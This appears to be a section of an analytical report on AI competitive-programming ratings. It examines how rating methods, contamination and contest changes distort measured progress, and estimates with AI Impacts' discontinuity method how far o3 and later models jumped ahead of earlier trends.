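Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe AI use directly and instead looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick corrections. These signs became more common among later groups of new users, but the change did not begin exactly when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out.

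Among users without a link to the ICPC or the IOI, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. After ChatGPT's release, a difference of one standard deviation in those signs corresponded to about 18 fewer points of rating gain, or 6% of the average gain. The relationship may not be causal, and it is small compared with the other effects on AI ratings. Slower learning from practice could weaken the field slightly, whereas AI help during contests makes the field look stronger.

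Models' ratings have fallen in newer rounds. In LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to around 1900 over a series of contests in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell nearly 600 points to around 1400. The LiveCodeBench Pro team suggests that problem setters may have started choosing problems that current models cannot solve, to make cheating harder. The style of contests may also have changed for other reasons.

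The fall could partly reflect chance, since a rating based on a few rounds can swing widely. But if setters do choose problems that current models do badly on, later ratings understate progress, because each new model is tested on problems chosen for its predecessors' weaknesses.

Seeing test problems in training can raise a model's rating. DeepSeek removed training text that shared any sequence of ten words or word fragments with a test problem or its solution, but this misses paraphrases, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. LiveCodeBench Pro collects problems as soon as they appear in a contest, before solutions are online. This prevents contamination only for models whose training data ended before the contest, so later models need newer contests. Contamination could also explain why ratings fall in newer rounds, since a model cannot have memorised solutions that did not exist when its training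 data ended.

### Constant shifts and changes in slope

A method that adds 500 points to every system's rating does not change the measured progress between them, but a method that shifts some ratings more than others distorts the trend. Several models have ratings from more than one group, so these two kinds of distortion can be compared.

| Model | OpenAI | DeepSeek | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro |
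|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 759 | – | 592 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 717 | – | 617 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 1134 | – | 557 |
| o1-mini | 1650 | 1820 | 1578 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 2029 | – | 1442 |
| o3-mini | 1697–2073 | – | – | 1777 |
| o4-mini | 2719 | – | – | 2116 |

DeepSeek's ratings for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are 577 and 587 points higher than those in LiveCodeBench Pro. But the gain from V3 to R1 is almost the same, at 895 points in DeepSeek's ratings and 885 in LiveCodeBench Pro's. If a developer keeps the contests, attempts and formula fixed, the measured gain can be sound even if both ratings are too high.

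But the shift was not the same for every model in DeepSeek's test. The test rated GPT-4o only 167 points higher than LiveCodeBench Pro did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 100 points higher, although the two used different versions of GPT-4o. DeepSeek's ten contests may have suited its own models by chance, or those models may have seen some of the solutions. Comparing models from different developers is therefore less reliable than comparing two models from the same developer in the same test.

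If the method's treatment of time, its basic formula and the strictness of its judge stay the same between evaluations, they mostly shift all systems' ratings in the same direction. The size of the shift varies between systems, but usually by less than the shift itself. Time matters more for a system that solves only a few easy problems, as AlphaCode did, and weak test cases help most when a single accepted program changes the whole result.

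Attempts, samples and tools are more likely to change how steeply ratings rise, because developers have increased them as models have become more capable. OpenAI's ratings rise by 1,911 points from GPT-4o to o4-mini. LiveCodeBench Pro tested both models with one attempt and no tools and found a rise of 1,524 points, about a fifth less.

Changes in the contests can make the rating trend steeper or flatter. Moving from Division 2 to Division 1 hid the improvement in DeepSeek-R1. A stronger human field, AI-assisted contestants and problems chosen to defeat models would make recent progress look slower, while contamination would make it look faster if newer models had seen more of the test problems. A strong prior would compress the scale by lowering the best models' ratings and raising the weakest models' ratings.

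Even ratings from one company can be hard to compare. OpenAI's o1 was rated 1673 in September 2024 and 1891 on the December chart, and the version released on 17 December was rated 2061. Some of the 388-point increase must reflect a better model, but OpenAI has not published a test of all three versions under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much came from the estimation method.

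## The rise measured in years of earlier progress

Although the ratings come from different methods, comparing them with the earlier pace of progress can show roughly how surprising a result was. At the pace set by AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2, AI systems would have reached o3's rating of 2724 in September 2028, about 3.8 years after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. This gap is sensitive to a few uncertain ratings, and it does not show whether the faster pace has lasted.

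### The AI Impacts method

The calculation follows AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, used this method to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It collected about ninety suggestions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and looked for measurable quantities connected with them, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day. For each data point, the group calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the new gain represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. If a quantity rises from $y_1$ at time $t_1$ to $y_2$ at time $t_2$, and the earlier gain was $r$ per year, the size of the jump in years is

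$$D=\frac{y_2-y_1}{r}-(t_2-t_1).$$

In the group's example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200 extra units represent 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a long pause followed by a return to the old trend does not count as a jump.

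AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calculates the earlier rate from the first and last points of the trend, so it requires at least two earlier points. It generally keeps the old trend after a single jump and starts a new, faster one only after two jumps in a row. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. A point that misses a line drawn through sparse or noisy data does not qualify, because such a miss is less surprising.

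Few events pass both tests. Across 37 technological trends, the project found ten robust jumps of more than 100 years of earlier progress and five of between 10 and 100 years. Another 48 events beat the best-guess trend by ten years or more but were not robust.

The closest parallel to contest ratings is computer chess, which also uses Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. A four-year jump in 2008 stood out because progress was otherwise so regular. AI Impacts (2015) also compared AlexNet, a neural network, with the previous two years of data from an image recognition contest, and found that its improvement amounted to less than ten years of progress. AlexNet's success in the 2012 contest still helped start the deep learning boom, so a result can be important even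 if it falls well short of the ten-year threshold.

### Two lines of earlier systems

o3's lead depends on which earlier systems define the trend. One line follows the best systems of any kind, which at first were AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2. The other follows general-purpose chat models, represented by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The table uses the dates on which developers announced or released each system.

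| | Best systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First point | AlphaCode, 1238 (2 February 2022) | GPT-4, 392 (14 March 2023) |
| Second point | AlphaCode 2, about 1650 (6 December 2023) | GPT-4o, 808 (13 May 2024) |
| Gain per year | 224 | 357 |
| Trend on 20 December 2024 | 1883 | 1024 |
| o3's lead over the trend | 841 points | 1,700 points |
| Years of prior progress | 3.8 | 4.8 |

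The highest rating rose 412 points in the 1.84 years from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2, or 224 points a year. o3 was rated 1,074 points above AlphaCode 2, a gain that would take 4.8 years at that rate. It came 1.04 years after AlphaCode 2, so it was 3.8 years ahead of the trend. The trend for general-purpose models starts lower and rises faster, and o3 was ahead of it by a year more.

The two trend lines give more different results for o1. By 12 September 2024, the trend for the best systems had reached 1822, 149 points above o1's rating of 1673. Against the general-purpose line, o1-preview was 0.9 years ahead and o1 was 2.1 years ahead. AlphaCode 2 had reached a similar rating earlier by drawing up to a million samples per problem, so the first reasoning models looked like a jump only in comparison with chat models that didn't use such heavy sampling.

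The size of o3's jump depends on how the full o1-ioi system is counted. That system competed in September 2024, but OpenAI did not publish its rating of 2214 until February 2025. If it counts from September, it was about 1.75 years ahead of the trend, and o3 added another 2.0 years three months later, for the same total of 3.8 years. If the trend is recalculated from AlphaCode to o1-ioi, the yearly gain is 374 points and o3's jump shrinks to 1.1 years. AI Impacts leaves such choices to the researcher's judgement, so its method alone does not produce a single number.

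### How little two points can support

A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit does not show how irregular progress normally is. AlphaCode 2 may have come unusually early or late, and earlier systems cannot show whether it did.

The best-systems estimate is especially sensitive to AlphaCode 2's rating, which affects both the slope and the starting point for o3. The next table shows the effect of changing one rating at a time.

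| Assumption | Earlier gain per year | o3's lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems, original ratings | 224 | 3.8 |
| AlphaCode 2 at 1500 | 142 | 7.6 |
| AlphaCode 2 at 1540 | 164 | 6.2 |
| AlphaCode 2 at 1778 | 294 | 2.2 |
| AlphaCode 2 at 1800 | 305 | 2.0 |
| o3 at 2100 | 224 | 1.0 |
| General-purpose models, original ratings | 357 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 at 600 | 178 | 10.1 |

Two of these alternatives come from known doubts about AlphaCode 2. Its rating could be about 1540 without the disputed problem rated 3200, and its median contest corresponds to 1778. Google DeepMind describes it as between Expert and Candidate Master, which could mean any rating from 1600 to 1900 and gives a lead of 4.7 to 1.3 years.

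The estimate that o3 is 3.8 years ahead is sensitive to errors in the two early ratings, and errors of 100 points are quite possible for both. If AlphaCode's rating were 100 points higher and AlphaCode 2's 100 points lower, o3 would be about 9 years ahead. If the errors went the other way, it would be 1.9 years ahead. The true figure is therefore probably between two and nine years.

The trend line for general-purpose models is no more reliable. GPT-4's rating of 392 is an average that includes zeros for about half of the simulations, and OpenAI did not report GPT-4o's rating in the same detail. A comparable rating for GPT-4 might be well above 392. If it were 600, progress before o3 would have been half as fast, and o3 would just pass the ten-year threshold. But that result depends on raising one doubtful rating by about 200 points, so it is not evidence of a robust jump.

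An o3 rating of 2100 would cut its lead to about a year, but the case for such a low figure is weak. That figure is close to the 2116 that LiveCodeBench Pro gave o4-mini-high for single attempts without tools. AlphaCode 2 used a million samples per problem and would also rate much lower with only one, so removing the advantage of extra samples from o3 alone makes the comparison less fair.

The result also depends on the shape of the trend. An exponential curve through the ratings of AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 would leave o3 only 2.2 years ahead. But the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponential result without changing anybody's chance of winning. The same shift would not affect the result from a straight line. A straight line also already implies exponential growth in the odds of placing higher, since every 400 points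 multiplies them by ten.

### A ten-year jump would have needed a rating of 4120

To be a ten-year jump on the line of best systems, a result in December 2024 would have needed a rating of about 4120, equivalent to 11.04 years of progress since AlphaCode 2. On the general-purpose line, it would have needed a rating of about 4590. Korotkevich had only just become the first person to pass 4000, and the highest rating in Codeforces's spring 2026 list was 3792.

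Simulated contests would have trouble producing a rating that reaches the ten-year threshold, even for a system that deserved one, because OpenAI's method gives no finite rating to a system that always wins. o3's failure to reach that threshold is therefore weak evidence that progress was ordinary.

This limit depends on the assumed pace of earlier progress. If AlphaCode 2 was rated 1500, a ten-year jump would have required a rating of about 3070, which is well within the range Codeforces can measure but higher than o3's rating. o3's lead over the best systems would equal ten years of earlier progress only if AlphaCode 2's rating were about 1450, below the range Google DeepMind gave.

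### Whether the pace stayed higher after o3

If o3 marked a break in the trend rather than a steepening, later ratings should rise from its level at the old rate of 224 points a year. That rate gives about 2980 for 12 February 2026, when Google reported 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The reported rating is 474 points higher, equal to another 2.1 years of progress at the old rate. Between o3 and Deep Think, the rating rose by 637 points a year, nearly three times as fast as before.

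At face value, this is good evidence that the rise steepened, but Google DeepMind did not use OpenAI's method. It gave Deep Think one attempt at each of 222 problems and did not explain how it calculated the rating. In a Codeforces post, dhuamanilu (2026) pointed out that Google labelled the result "No tools", whereas o3 could run code. Tools and more submissions would probably have helped Deep Think, but its parallel reasoning and the undisclosed formula may have raised its rating.

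*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) provides a better comparison. It describes an internal test on 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held between May and November 2025. DeepSeek generated 32 programs per problem and submitted ten of them in random order. It scored each solved problem with the median-score rule from OpenAI's o3 test, then averaged the expected ratings across contests.

The next table compares three reported ratings with what each model would have scored if progress had returned to the old rate after o3. The ratings for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both come from DeepSeek's test.

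| Model | Reported rating | Predicted at 224 a year | Predicted at 357 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (12 February 2026) | 3455 | 2981 | 3133 |
| GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) | 3168 | 2994 | 3154 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (24 April 2026) | 3206 | 3024 | 3203 |

A break followed by growth at the old general-purpose rate closely fits the results on DeepSeek's test. The predictions are 14 points too low for GPT-5.4 and 3 points too low for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the slower rate from the AlphaCode systems, both models score about 180 points above the prediction, compared with 474 for Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week after Deep Think, scored 3052 on DeepSeek's test.

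The close fit is partly luck, because the tests still differ in how submissions were chosen. OpenAI chose o3's ten submissions from 1,162 ranked samples, while DeepSeek chose at random. Based on the number of problems o3 would have solved with ten random samples, its rating would probably have been roughly 300 points lower. With o3 at about 2420, the predictions for GPT-5.4 would be around 2690 and 2850, and its actual rating of 3168 would again suggest that the rise had steepened.

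Other differences could have raised or lowered the models' ratings. The contests DeepSeek used had been over for months when it published its results, so some solutions may have been in the models' training data. But AI help may have strengthened the human competitors by 2025, which would lower the models' ratings. DeepSeek also averaged ratings from separate contests. A first place can have a large effect on such an average, and DeepSeek's paper does not explain how it treated contests that a model won.

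The evidence that progress sped up is therefore moderately good, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain. The best AI rank among human competitors also improved, from about 175th for o3 in December 2024, according to observers, to 23rd for V4-Pro, according to its developer, DeepSeek.

Later ratings are limited evidence of how fast the best systems kept improving. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports 3471 for a compact model. If the best rating had kept rising by 637 points a year after Deep Think, it would have been around 3800 by then, but a compact model from a different developer does not show how good the best systems had become. The paper also gives V4-Pro a rating of 3348, 142 points higher than before, and V4-Flash 3289, 237 points higher. DeepSeek had released newer versions of both over the summer, so these increases could come from better models, a changed test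 or both.

### What the yearly contests add

IOI scores provide a check that does not depend on estimated ratings. Live AI scores rose from 0.59 times the gold threshold in 2024 to 1.22 times in 2025 and 1.48 times in 2026. No comparable AI entry exists from before 2024, so we cannot tell how far the 2024 or 2025 results were above an earlier trend. We can only compare the second yearly gain with the first.

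The second gain was less than half as large as the first, 0.26 compared with 0.63, but this doesn't establish that progress slowed after 2025. OpenAI entered its strongest reasoning models in 2025, while the 2026 entry came from NVIDIA, which used its own open-weight model. A perfect score in 2026 would also have been only 1.66 times the threshold, so no system could have repeated the first gain. The olympiad results are evidence of a large improvement between 2024 and 2025, but are of little use for estimating the rate of progress afterwards.

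The AtCoder finals had more room to show progress after 2025, when OpenAI's model finished second to Psyho in the heuristic division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes the next final, which lasted two days. The organisers chose a problem they thought would suit humans, but OpenAI's system won by a huge margin. Psyho guessed that the human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that the difference was hard to quantify.

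In the same year, OpenAI entered the algorithm division for the first time and won that too. According to Understanding AI, its models had not been good enough to compete there the year before. These results make it unlikely that progress stopped after the jump to o3, but we cannot calculate a yearly rate of progress from them, because a better place in one contest cannot be converted into rating points and OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used in either year.

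### The same question in other measures of AI

If progress had sped up only in contest programming, a peculiarity of Codeforces might be responsible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration in broader measures. These included its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a human.

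In early estimates, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before o1-preview came out, which fits poorly with reasoning models being the only cause. However, a method that looks for a single change in trend in noisy data can easily misdate it by a few months.

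A later, more careful study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, tested how well the curve predicted models from the following months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This guards against curves that match the past well only because they are flexible.

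Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model, described the data best overall. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smooth, upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the exact form of the acceleration is uncertain.

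The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The series also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short to detect a modest change. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Software can also check answers in contest programming, so these findings should apply to it better than to most other work.

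According to an Epoch AI update with data from September 2026, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for other models. When o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, the fitted line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, equivalent to about 0.7 years of earlier progress. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the line for other models, or 2.9 years ahead.

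Only about a quarter of that lead comes from the initial step, and the rest comes from the steeper slope. For the best contest systems, the step accounts for most of the lead. Deep Think was 1,315 points above an extension of the AlphaCode trend in February 2026, and 841 of those points came with o3. If both calculations are roughly right, contest programming had an unusually large jump and a smaller increase in slope. The step in the index is uncertain, though, because individual models scatter around both lines by several points.

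A few informal forecasts show how observers saw the change. In December 2023, the programmer who reconstructed AlphaCode 2's rating did not expect AI to solve competitive programming soon. In September 2024, a contestant argued that o1's approach could never reach 2400, and was proved wrong within three months. Noam Brown's 2025 forecast about selection procedures held up. But Brown worked on these models and had better information than the others, so the forecasts do not prove that progress had become easier to predict.

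### The case for a break caused by reinforcement learning

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives the clearest statement of the view that reinforcement learning on reasoning caused the jump. It attributes the rise from GPT-4o to o1 to this training, and o3's performance to more of it. A company only has to discover how to train a model to reason once, so the discovery could produce a break in the trend, with ratings rising quickly while the company applies the method and then at a more normal pace.

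The best evidence comes from two DeepSeek models that differ mainly in the new training. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning and other further training to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and released the two models 25 days apart. R1's rating was higher than V3's by 895 points in DeepSeek's test and by 885 points in LiveCodeBench Pro. At the rate general-purpose models had improved before, a gain of that size would have taken about 2.5 years. Neither a larger base model nor a change in the rating method can explain it.

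If this were the whole explanation, most of the rise should have come when companies first introduced the method. But on the line of best systems, o1 was below the trend and the jump came with o3. OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more computation than o1, according to its paper. The invention made the jump possible, but a large part of it seems to have come from using much more of the same training. A one-time break also doesn't easily explain why Deep Think was well above the old rate more than a year later, unless most of that difference is due to Google's method.

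### The case for faster growth bought with computation

Once reasoning models could turn extra computation into better programs, developers could use more computation for reinforcement learning, and they could let models think longer or draw more samples for each problem. If both uses of computation grew faster than ordinary training runs had, ratings would rise faster for as long as that growth lasted. Epoch AI takes a similar view. It finds a steeper slope and lists heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time among the likely causes.

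DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating rises from 2919 in "High" mode to 3206 in "Max" mode, which lets it think longer. The difference of 287 points equals 1.3 years of progress at the AlphaCode rate. The smaller V4-Flash gains 236 points. DeepSeek allowed up to 128,000 tokens of context in High mode and 384,000 in Max mode. It also trained the two modes with different length penalties, so the gain does not come only from spending more time on an answer.

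This kind of steepening could be temporary. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly at first because they had spent little on it before. o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose only with the logarithm of computation. If ratings follow the same pattern and each tenfold increase in computation adds 300 points, a developer gains 300 points a year while it raises computation tenfold annually, but only about 140 a year if it can later only triple it.

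Falling costs suggest that extra computation at answer time is not the main cause of the most recent gains. By a very rough estimate, o3's test may have cost several thousand dollars per problem. In 2026, Gemini 4 Argon achieved a perfect score on Vals AI's olympiad problems at an average cost of $5.31 per problem. The problems differ, but such a large drop in cost would be hard to explain if the gains had come merely from more computation per answer. Greater spending on training could still explain the improvement, since the cost per problem does not include it.

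### The case for an effect of measurement

Zheng and colleagues provide the strongest argument against reading much into the differences between ratings. They found that submission order, contest choice and chance can each move a rating by hundreds of points, and they advise strongly against comparing such ratings in isolation. Part of the apparent jump could therefore come from the tests, though they do not claim that the overall rise is an illusion.

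In repeated runs, one model's mean rating over eight contests varied by 349 points. If o3's rating were off by that much in either direction, its lead over the best systems could be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.3 years. In December 2024, raoxj argued that o3's reasoning was closer to that of a contestant rated 2200 or 2300, which would reduce the lead to between 1.4 and 1.9 years. On the general-purpose line, the methods changed along with the models. GPT-4o had no selection strategy designed for contests, while o3's ten submissions came from more than a thousand ranked samples.

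Measurement cannot easily explain the whole jump, though. To erase o3's lead over the best systems, its true rating would have to be about 1883, or 841 points below the one OpenAI reported. With one random sample per problem, o3 solved as many problems as would be expected of a contestant rated about 2150. That comparison does not account for time, but it puts a single sample from o3 above the trend set by systems that drew up to a million samples.

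The rise is also large when every model is tested the same way. LiveCodeBench Pro gave each model one attempt and no tools, and rated o4-mini-high 1,524 points above GPT-4o, which came out eleven months earlier. At the earlier general-purpose rate of 357 points a year, a model with o4-mini-high's rating would have arrived about 3.3 years later than it did. That rate comes from OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because LiveCodeBench Pro has no comparable rating for GPT-4. Better measurements of the new models therefore cannot remove the uncertainty about how fast the old ones were improving.
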